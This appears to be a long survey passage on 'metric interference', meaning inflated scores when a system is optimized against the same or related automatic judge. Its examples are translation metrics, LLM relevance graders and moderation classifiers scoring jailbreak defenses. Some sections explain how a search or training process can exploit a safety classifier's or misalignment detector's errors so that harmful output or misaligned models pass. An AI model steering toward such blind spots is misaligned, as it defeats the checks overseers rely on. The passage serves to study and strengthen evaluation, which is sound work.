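A translation model usually writes the likeliest next word at each step, which is called greedy decoding. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples N candidate translations h₁ to h_N of a source text x and uses them as references for each other. With a metric M, each candidate's score is

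score(h) = (1/N) × Σ M(x, h, hⱼ)

where the sum runs over the candidates. The system returns the highest-scoring candidate, the one that agrees best with the others according to the metric. This is a form of best-of-N with a translation metric in the loop.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating with the same or related metrics. They had a 7-billion-parameter model translate from English to Chinese, generating 20 candidates for each text. The last column shows MetricX, another neural metric, for which lower scores are better.

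| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 1.42 |

Each metric gives its best score to the translations it selected. Ordinarily, a lead of more than one COMET point means that people would prefer the leading system more than 90% of the time. On this language pair, selection raised the COMET score by more than one point and improved the MetricX score, but it worsened the BLEURT and chrF scores. On the other three pairs, selection improved the scores on all the neural metrics.

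The same pattern appeared with language-model judges. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting outputs with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with another judge, InstructScore, greatly improved InstructScore's own score and lowered COMET to 81.00. The Prometheus 2 score rose only to 3.66, about a quarter of the gain from selecting with Prometheus 2 itself.

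To see where the inflation arises, Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations. When the improvement came from a model ten times larger, without COMET selection, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. When it came from COMET selection, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of the texts, and for roughly a third COMET showed the more favorable change. Texts with no change in chrF still gained almost two COMET points on average.

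Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET in the same way, though less strongly. The two metrics were trained on similar data, and their scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. A metric that wasn't used for selection can therefore be inflated too, even if its score falls. On this language pair, BLEURT selection slightly lowered the average COMET score, but by less than the large drop in chrF would normally imply.

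The same concern applies to toxicity classifiers. Detoxify was the second classifier used to evaluate TIDE, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that it was trained on three datasets released by Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective. Lower Detoxify scores are therefore weaker evidence that TIDE reduced toxicity than lower scores from an unrelated classifier would be.

Because chrF penalizes a good translation that uses different words from the reference, Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. One entry, Tower-v2, used COMET to select its translations, while GPT-4 did not. When the two systems differed from a rival by the same amount in human scores, the difference in COMET scores was larger for Tower-v2. The two systems also differ in other ways, so something other than COMET selection could contribute. However,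 the competition's rankings are also consistent with an effect from selection, since automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs and human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

Switching to another metric did little to correct this. The next table shows how well several metrics agreed with human raters about which system was better in pairs that included Tower-v2. The agreement score also accounts for how confident the metric and the raters were, and 1 is perfect agreement. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

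| Metric | Against all rivals | Against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used for selection) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

COMET agreed with human ratings as well as the neural metrics that had no role in the selection did. Those metrics presumably share enough of COMET's errors that scoring with them instead brought no benefit. Of the four metrics, chrF is the least related to COMET, but it agreed with human ratings least because it is a poor metric to begin with. In response, Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction method that combines several metrics.

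Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Four copies of a small model each trained on 80,000 examples, selected either at random or using one of three metrics. On each of those three metrics, the model trained on data selected with it scored best, but the data selected with CometKiwi, a metric related to COMET, improved results on all nine metrics. This fits the earlier argument that trained models have less scope to exploit a judge than test-time defenses do.

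### A reranking study with human raters

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, kept selection and evaluation apart from the start. Qwen2.5 models of five sizes wrote up to 1,024 translations of each text. CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, chose among them, and the researchers left it out of the evaluation. Four bilingual raters scored 50 texts per model size, translated from English to Japanese, with and without selection:

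| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

People preferred the selected translations at every model size. This is the most direct evidence in the three fields that optimizing an automatic score can produce a large, real gain. Raters gave the human reference translations 73.5, slightly less than the largest model's selected translations, but with 50 texts a one-point difference could easily be chance.

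In Tan and colleagues' results, each model with selection beat the next size up without it, but the smallest scored 62.2, well below the 67.1 that the 32-billion-parameter model reached with a single translation. These results don't fully support their conclusion that small models with selection consistently outperform larger models without it. The string-matching metrics BLEU and chrF understated the benefit of selection and never ranked a smaller model above a larger one. A drop in chrF like the one Pombal and colleagues observed therefore isn't enough to show that translations got worse.

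The results differed for translation into Icelandic, for which models have far less training data. As the number of candidates grew, all the neural metrics rose steadily, but BLEU and chrF dropped sharply for every model except the largest. Many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and neither CometKiwi nor the neural metrics used to check its choices penalized this. The human evaluation covered only Japanese, so nobody measured how much quality was lost. Anyone who relied only on neural metrics, even several that were not used for selection, would have reported an improvement.

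### Search engines that rerank with their own grader

A search engine ranks documents by how relevant they seem to a query. Traditionally, human assessors grade the documents, and the engine scores well if it put the best ones at the top. UMBRELA, an open-source tool, has a language model assign the grades instead. Developers can also use such a tool inside the search engine to move the highest-graded documents to the top. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, see no fundamental difference between grading and reranking, since both predict relevance.

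*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting circularity with BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. If BM25's own top ten results defined which documents are relevant, it would score perfectly on those ten, however poor they were. TSA's zeros arise in much the same way.

Clarke and Dietz tested the effect on 75 systems from a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. They simulated what would have happened if every team had added UMBRELA as a final reranking step, using the same UMBRELA grades that the organizers had used for scoring. The reranked results were consistently better than the originals by human grades. In a real submission, one team had also improved the organizers' baseline by reranking it with a language model, which moved it from 9th to 4th place according to human assessors.

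The automatic scores rose much more than the scores based on human grades. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is ideal, twelve of the reranked systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

Clarke and Dietz compared the automatic and human rankings of systems with Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order)

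A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Systems compared | Original systems | After reranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs that the automatic and human rankings put in opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. For the top five after reranking, tau was −0.40, so the automatic ranking was closer to the reverse of the human one. This is weak evidence because five systems form only ten pairs. Seven of those pairs were in opposite order, and a random ranking would do at least that badly 24% of the time. Human assessors had also graded only 27 of the 301 queries, which adds noise to every comparison between systems with similar scores.

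A system can also exploit the grader without using the same tool. To demonstrate the risk, one team built a submission around GPT-4o's relevance judgments. It came 5th in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language-model judges have a "clear and substantial bias" toward rankers built on language models. COMET scores are similarly inflated when translations are selected with BLEURT.

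The same thing can happen when a system writes a report from the documents it finds. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report writer that uses the evaluator's own prompt to check each draft sentence and discards any that its citation doesn't support. Their early results from TREC 2025 show the automatic citation score rising from 0.83 to 0.99 with this filter. All the filtered variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the score barely distinguished them. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks used different tasks, so subtracting one set of scores from the other would be misleading, but the human ratings did separate the methods. One team member who read two sample reports found the filtered report's citations more faithful, so the filter may have helped readers too.

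Such measurements are still scarce. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many studies warn against using the same language model to rank and grade, but that there is little empirical work on the effect.

### How well the three fields agree

This evidence suggests that optimizing an automatic score usually brings real gains, that the score overstates them, and that it is least reliable for ranking strong systems. The numbers support some of these claims better than others.

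The strongest evidence is for real gains, which human raters confirmed in all three fields. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that the same holds for other kinds of retrieval judge, but expresses doubt that safeguards built into the evaluator can last. Icelandic is a cautionary case, where selection seems to have done damage because the model wrote poorly and the metrics couldn't detect its particular faults.

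The evidence for overstated gains is good in retrieval and translation but not in detoxification. In retrieval, automatic scores exceeded human scores by at least 0.23 for the twelve top-scoring reranked systems. Some gap existed before reranking, but it was only 0.18 even for an original system that Clarke and Dietz single out as an outlier, with scores of 0.81 and 0.63. Reranking therefore widened the usual gap by more than 0.05. In translation, the scales of metrics and raters differ too much for a similar subtraction, but gains were consistently larger on the metric used for selection than on related metrics. In detoxification, Perspective overstated the remaining toxicity, which tends to understate the gain.

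Automatic rankings are least reliable for strong systems. The main reason is that these systems differ by small amounts, so a modest error in any metric is enough to swap them, and overlap is a smaller factor. Reranking with UMBRELA lowered tau by 0.21 among the top 60 systems but by only 0.07 among the top 20, where agreement was already poor. In translation, when the competing systems were strong, agreement with people fell by about 0.15 for COMET and by about 0.17 for XCOMET and MetricX, which had no role in selection. Overlap does make the problem worse by bringing systems closer together. After reranking, twelve of them were within 0.04 of each other by human grades.

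### Why the sizes may not carry over to safety

Every translation is better or worse to some degree, so each one contributes to the measured gain. A harm rate depends on a yes-or-no verdict, and the overstatement changes greatly with how common harmful answers are. Take again the resampling defense (15% miss rate, 5% false-alarm rate), scored by its own classifier:

| Harmful before the defense | Measured drop (points) | True drop (points) | Measured drop ÷ true drop |
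|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 13.0 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 29.0 | 23.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 77.0 | 31.3 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 84.2 | 5.0 | 16.8 |

The score is most accurate in the middle of the table. On ordinary traffic, where harmful answers are rare, most of the measured drop comes from harmless answers that the classifier wrongly flagged. On successful jailbreaks, most of the harm remains. A single ratio taken from translation or retrieval would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

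When harmful answers are rare, people also have to read far more text to check a defense. Tan and colleagues could detect a large gain with 50 texts per model. In the 1% case above, the defense leaves about one harmful answer in 630, so people could read 300 answers and most likely find none, whether or not the classifier had a serious fault. Welbl and colleagues dealt with rarity by oversampling text with high scores, which works for finding false alarms but not for checking a defense like TSA. TSA's successful answers all score below 0.1, so any harmful ones among them are by definition ones the classifier missed.

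The inputs also differ, because people write jailbreaks to get harmful text past safeguards, whereas nobody writes a news article or a search query to make a translation metric or a relevance grader fail. Wording that disguises the harm may raise both the model's rate of harmful answers and the classifier's miss rate. The Icelandic translations are probably a better guide to such prompts than the Japanese ones, because the Icelandic output was also unlike the text used to train the metrics to predict human ratings.

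Finally, human ratings are a less reliable standard in safety. A bilingual reader can tell whether a Japanese sentence conveys the meaning of an English one, but most raters lack the expertise to judge whether instructions would help someone build a weapon. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged only whether the model was trying to comply.

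## Ways to separate the optimizer from the evaluator

People can't read every answer a defense produces, so proposals for separating the optimizer from the evaluator differ mainly in how they use a small number of human labels. Some use no human labels and change the judge instead.

Separating the optimizer from the evaluator can change a result substantially, as research on rare classes in tabular data shows. When a class is rare, such as fraudulent payments, developers sometimes generate synthetic examples of it. SMOTEFUNA, one method for doing this, accepts a synthetic example if it passes the same check that the field's standard test applies, so the method's measured error is zero by construction. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) reports that, under a corrected test, up to 88% of the accepted examples belonged to the common class.

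### Judges from a different lineage

A team can score its defense with one or more judges from other developers. This takes little extra work because the answers are already saved. But models from different developers may have learned from the same text, or from each other's output, so using another developer's judge is only weak evidence that its errors will be different.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such connections matter in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If two students are equally good and each judge prefers its own student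 62% of the time, that average is 50% and the score is 24%.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Judge's answers trained that model, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Judge's answers trained that model, other prompts | 22.3% |
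| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

A model trained to copy a judge kept almost all of the judge's preferences. This matters for defenses that use a probe or smaller classifier trained on the judge's labels. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret because the older judges (GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0) are also weaker, and their noisier verdicts could hide a preference.

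The scores also varied between pairs of judges from different companies, which lineage doesn't explain. With Mistral students, leakage was 16.4% when the judges were Llama 3.3 and Gemini, but −0.1% when they were Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Because the score compares two judges, a score near zero can mean that neither favors its own student or that both prefer the same kinds of answers. In the second case, GPT-4o would be a poor independent check on Llama 3.3, even though the models come from different companies.

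Asking a judge whether it recognizes a related model's writing doesn't help, because the three judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified which student model wrote an answer 82% of the time, largely from style and format. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

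Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the judge's preferences between pairs of answers rather than from answers the judge generated. This fits the small judge-specific gains in DACE and ShallowDefend, which also came from training rather than test-time search.

Using more judges helps only where their errors differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges from different families erred in the same direction, though its own experiments used only one family. Iyengar's math data also suggest that errors overlap heavily. If every available judge misses the same 5% of harmful answers, a panel that flags an answer whenever any member does will still miss that 5%. Adding judges also increases the panel's false alarms. If ten judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe answers, and their false alarms are independent, the panel will flag about 40%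 of safe answers.

### Splitting the human labels

A developer with many human labels can split them in half and train a separate classifier on each half. The developer can then use one classifier to optimize the defense and the other to compute the reported score.

Reinforcement learning uses the same idea. In Q-learning, a program estimates the long-run value of each action and updates its estimates using the highest-valued action available at the next step. Because of the winner's curse, this makes the program overoptimistic. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, that learn from different experience. It updates A toward

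reward + γ × (B's value for the next action that A rates highest)

where γ discounts future rewards. A's lucky errors can affect which action the program picks, but not the value it records for that action. In the earlier example of three options worth zero, the winner's own estimate averages 0.85, while an independent second estimate of the same option averages zero.

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) applied a split of this kind to drug design. The researchers divided each of three datasets in half and trained a classifier on one half to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein. Search programs then looked for new molecules that this classifier scored highly. Two control classifiers scored the same molecules without guiding the search. One was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the other on the unused half. The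 guiding classifier's score kept rising, while the control scores stalled at lower values and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the guiding classifier and its data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, disputed this explanation. Before any search, they compared the classifiers on a held-out 10% of the molecules. On the molecules that the guiding classifier scored highest, its scores and those of the other-half classifier already differed by about 0.3. For the protein EGFR, molecules with guiding scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had other-half scores below 0.2. Given this initial disagreement, the control scores during the search were no lower than expected. The gap nearly disappeared on two tasks where the classifiers agreed beforehand and the search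 started from molecules like those in the training data.

The guiding score is still too high under either explanation. The reply changes only the cause, since the winner's curse alone can produce the gap. A safety team could make the same comparison by measuring how often the second classifier flags two groups of answers to similar prompts: undefended answers that the in-loop classifier scores below 0.1, and answers that the search pushed below 0.1. Equal rates would point to ordinary selection, as in resampling. A higher rate after the search would suggest that the search steers toward the in-loop classifier's errors.

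Splitting the labeled data leaves less for each classifier. The drug datasets had at most 842 molecules, and one had only 40 active molecules, so each half was very small. Large datasets lose less from splitting. By the growth law that Aouad and colleagues measured for reward models, halving 300,000 comparisons gives up about a tenth of what a team gains by going from 600 to 300,000. Renz and colleagues suggest stopping the search when the control score stops rising, but this makes the control classifier part of the optimization, so the team needs a third classifier for the reported score.

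The main weakness is that classifiers trained on two halves of the same labels share any errors that come from the labels or the model design. In the drug study, Langevin and colleagues found that one program generated implausible molecules, including some with long chains of sulfur bonds, even on the tasks where all three scores agreed. The classifier trained on the other half of the labels didn't detect the problem.

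### Sealed and rationed evaluators

An outside organization can keep the evaluation classifier private. The developers submit their finished defense, and the organization runs it on prompts they haven't seen and reports back only a harm rate. Because the defense can't query the classifier, it can't optimize against it directly.

Teams in TREC, the search engine evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have long similarly submitted their results before assessors grade them. Kaggle's private test sets work in much the same way. Submitting the defense itself is safer than submitting saved answers, because a team could choose which answers to save.

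An organization that allows repeated submissions can also limit how much information it returns. If it reports only a harm rate rounded to the nearest percentage point, each result has 101 possible values, so ten submissions reveal at most 67 bits about the evaluator and its prompts. Thresholdout would reveal even less. TSA's search, in comparison, can use up to 180,000 moderation scores on 2,000 prompts.

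Keeping the judge secret or limiting queries to it doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the sealed judge misses the same harmful answers as the in-loop classifier, a defense can benefit from those misses without querying the sealed judge. Secrecy also makes these errors harder for outsiders to find, so the organization should at least publish the judge's error rates on human-labeled answers from recent defenses. It should also keep the judge's version fixed and record it, since updates like Perspective's can change the scores of saved text.

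### Correcting a judge's reading

Human labels can reveal how wrong a judge is. Rearranging the identity between measured and true harm rates gives a correction for a judge with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f:

true harm rate = (reading − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the earlier resampling example, an independent second judge with m = 0.15 and f = 0.05 measured 10.1% after the defense. The correction gives (0.101 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 6.4%. The true rate was 6.3%, and the difference is due to rounding.

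The correction works only if m and f describe the defended answers. Suppose a team measures m = 0.15 on undefended answers, but the harmful answers that survive the defense are harder for the judge to detect:

| Actual miss rate on defended answers | Reading | Corrected with m = 0.15 | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 4.7% | −0.4% | 6.3% |

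A negative harm rate is at least obviously wrong. The middle row is more dangerous because 3.6% looks reasonable but is little more than half the true rate. The method can also fail even when the team knows the right value. With m = 1, the denominator is only −0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the reading changes the result by 20 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between regions of the output space. A simpler safeguard is to report a range. If a team knows only that the judge's miss rate m is between 0.15 and 0.50, and its false-positive rate f is 0.05, then a measured rate of 7.9% corresponds to a true rate between 3.6% and 6.4%.

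A high agreement rate cannot replace m and f. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of the answers can misstate the overall rate by as much as 1 − r. For example, if 10% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer safe has 90% agreement but reports a harm rate of zero.

### How much reading a judge can save

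To measure the miss rate m on defended answers, people have to find harmful ones. If 6.3% of the answers are harmful, reading 300 yields about 19, which is a small sample for estimating m. But if the 300 were drawn at random from what the defense returned, their labels also give a direct estimate of the harm rate that requires no assumptions about the judge.

The number of answers read limits how low a harm rate the readers can confirm. If they find no harm in 300 answers, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 1%, because a defense with a 1% harm rate would produce 300 harmless answers about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers. These limits hold only if the readers judge the answers correctly, which is doubtful for technical subjects.

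*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many machine verdicts. People read a random sample, and the judge scores both that sample and the answers nobody read. In the version Dorner and colleagues analyze, the estimate can be written as

harm rate = H + λ × (J₁ − J₂)

where H is the share of the sample that people call harmful, J₁ is the judge's harm rate on the unread answers, J₂ is its rate on the sample, and λ is a weight. Suppose people find 22 harmful answers among 300 (7.3%), while the judge flags 12% of the sample but only 10.1% of the unread answers. The sample then probably contains more harmful answers than usual by chance, and with λ = 0.5 the estimate drops to 6.4%.

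The judge's errors don't bias this estimate, because they affect J₁ and J₂ equally on average. A poor judge just adds little information. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and the largest possible saving is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using the same random samples can do better.

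For the independent judge in the resampling example, the limit is 1.7, so 300 human labels are at most as informative as 517. With the weight λ set to 1, as in the original form of the method, they would be equivalent to only about 324. If the judge misses every harmful answer that the classifier misses, 300 labels are equivalent to 301.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can save at most half of the human labeling when its rate of agreement with people is no higher than the evaluated model's score. In a safety evaluation, that score is the share of safe answers, which is also how often a judge that called everything safe would agree with people. As a defense improves, a judge therefore has to be more accurate to replace the same share of human labeling. If a defense leaves 2% of answers harmful, a judge has to agree with people on more than 98% of them before it can save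 more than half the labeling. A judge that was wrong on 1% could save at most three-quarters of it.

The experiments used general benchmarks rather than safety benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts saved less than a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped a little. Sampling separately from groups of similar answers rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for leading models.

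### Adjusting a score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction method for machine translation that needs no human labels. They take translations from a system that didn't use COMET for selection and train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics. For a system that did select with COMET, they replace the COMET scores with the predicted ones. The idea is that selection inflates COMET more than the other metrics, so a prediction based on those metrics should be less inflated.

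The improvement was small. The table shows agreement with human raters on pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, the entry that used COMET:

| Score | Against all rivals | Against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Pombal and colleagues also tried 18 combinations of input metrics and training systems, and the best reached 0.8656 against all rivals. They compared all 18 on the same human ratings, so some of that lead probably comes from picking the highest score (the winner's curse). Combinations that used only string-matching metrics scored 0.60 to 0.65, much worse than COMET itself.

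A safety team could try the same approach by using undefended answers to learn how to predict moderation scores from other judges' scores. But this assumes the other judges' errors stay small after the defense is applied. If they all pass a disguised harmful answer, the predicted score will also wrongly indicate that the answer is safe. The result is still a moderation score, so people would have to check it before anyone could treat it as a harm rate.

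Adjustments that use human labels seem more promising. Li and colleagues tested five remedies for a judge's preference for related models, using human verdicts as the standard. Calibrating the judge on a held-out set reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered it only to 15.6, and the other three remedies, which included rewriting the answers, increased it slightly. Rewriting had lowered the leakage score in their earlier test, so a method can make two judges' verdicts more alike without bringing them closer to human verdicts.

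### Whether systems can absorb any judge

Dietz, a retrieval researcher at the University of New Hampshire, objects to all judge-based safeguards, arguing that developers can build anything they put in an evaluator into a system too. A system can train against a panel of judges, or learn what raises a judge's score even when the judge's prompt keeps changing.

The argument concerns how a field changes over time more than any single paper. Researchers first confirm that a judge agrees with people about the systems that exist at the time. Developers then find that the judge improves their systems and build it in. The leaderboard now ranks systems partly by how well they imitate the judge, but people still accept the original validation and nobody notices the change. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments on each year's submissions, because developers can't turn those into a reusable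 component.

Dietz agrees that building in a judge produces gains that people confirm, so the objection is only to measuring those gains with the same judge. The objection doesn't rule out testing with judges that developers could build in but haven't. Developers can't have optimized an existing defense for a judge that nobody outside the testing organization has seen, and a judge that takes an hour per answer is too slow to use inside a chatbot. Both protections are temporary, since another team can train a fast imitation from the judge's published verdicts.

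Human judgment isn't entirely separate from the optimizer either. A reward model trained on human preferences imitates people within the system, and companies have used Chatbot Arena's human votes to choose among private variants of their models. New readers can still expose the reward model's errors in imitating people, but they can't expose a mistake that most people make, such as believing a confident but wrong technical explanation.

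The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) argues that using a detector to check finished systems weakens it less than optimizing against it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random, training a new model each time until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, and slight changes are enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance stays near 10%.

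This is the same formula as for resampling, with misaligned models in place of harmful answers. Training against the test corresponds to a defense that steers toward its classifier's errors. The post includes the caveat that real validation isn't random, because developers use earlier results to choose what to try next.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the final chance depends on two quantities:

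odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

Optimizing against a classifier can make the classifier useless as a test and still help, if the share of safe answers rises enough. Suppose random draws are safe 10% of the time, and resampling raises this to 50%. A gradient search that made 60% of answers safe would do better, even if its classifier then passed every harmful answer. The reply still accepts that anyone who only wants to *measure* alignment should avoid optimizing the measure. A team can therefore optimize against its best classifier, as long as it measures the result with something else.

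### What a paper should report

Readers can judge how separate the optimizer and evaluator are only if researchers report every use of each classifier, including generating training labels, choosing thresholds, stopping the search and scoring the results. Ma and colleagues nearly do this in the ShallowDefend paper. They name the classifier that supplied the external reward and the different model that scored the main results, and warn that a judge-based reward "entangles the training signal with the evaluation metric".

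Researchers should count queries to the in-loop classifier and give rival defenses the same number. For TSA, that would mean comparing it with plain resampling that uses up to 90 queries per prompt.

Plotting harm, as scored by an outside judge, against search effort would show whether more search has started to increase harm. The plot should show groups of prompts separately. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the conditions that make safety hacking certain in the limit hold on, say, 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking approaches at least 5% as the number of draws grows. Steady improvement on the other 95% could hide this until the number of draws is large.

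Finally, a harm rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless prompts and some measure of usefulness. ShallowDefend's self-verified training raised Llama 3.1-8B's average safety score from 59.9% to 90.4%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused, from 10.0% to 20.4% on the XSTest benchmark and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but readers can dispute this because the paper reports the numbers.

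### An evaluation worked through

Suppose a team has built a defense like TSA, which searches for an answer that OpenAI's moderation service scores below 0.1. An evaluation could proceed as follows:

1. The team chooses all settings on one set of prompts, using any judge it likes, and then freezes the defense.
2. An outside group runs it on 2,000 new jailbreak prompts and 300 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. It also runs the undefended model, a plain filter that refuses, and resampling with the same limit of 90 queries.
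3. All four runs start from the same first answer to each prompt. The group saves exactly what a user would receive, along with the best answer found after 9, 27 and 90 queries.
4. A judge that had no role in development, and is neither an OpenAI model nor related to the defended model, scores everything. Its scores supply the plot of harm against search effort.
5. Two people read each sampled answer without knowing which defense produced it, and a third settles disagreements.

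Starting all three defenses from the same first answer saves a lot of reading. If that answer scores below 0.1, all three return it unchanged, so people need to read it only once. The defenses can differ only on prompts where the first answer scores 0.1 or higher.

In an example with invented numbers, the first answer passes on 1,420 prompts and fails on 580. People read answers to 300 prompts from each group and to the 300 harmless prompts.

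| Defense | Harmful, first answer passed | Harmful, first answer failed | Overall harm rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 300 | 264 of 300 | 30.0% | 9 of 300 |
| Filter and refuse | the same 19 | 0 | 4.5% | 24 of 300 |
| Resampling | the same 19 | 60 of 300 | 10.3% | 10 of 300 |
| Gradient search | the same 19 | 33 of 300 | 7.7% | 15 of 300 |

Each overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. For the gradient search, that is 0.71 × 6.3% + 0.29 × 11%. All three defenses would have a harm rate of zero under the moderation service's own threshold.

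The search removes about three-quarters of the harm. It beats resampling by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the gradient adds something beyond access to the classifier. It is unclear whether the search causes more refusals than resampling, because 15 and 10 out of 300 are too close to distinguish. The plain filter leaves the least harm, so a developer who can accept its extra refusals doesn't need the search.

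Most research groups could manage the reading. People would have to read 1,200 answers to the jailbreak prompts, since the filter's stock refusals need no reading. With two readers each spending two minutes per answer, this would take 80 hours in total, plus the time for the harmless prompts.

Of the 7.7 points of harm that remain after the gradient search, 4.5 come from first answers that the moderation service wrongly passed. Improving the search can't remove that harm, so the team would need a better classifier.
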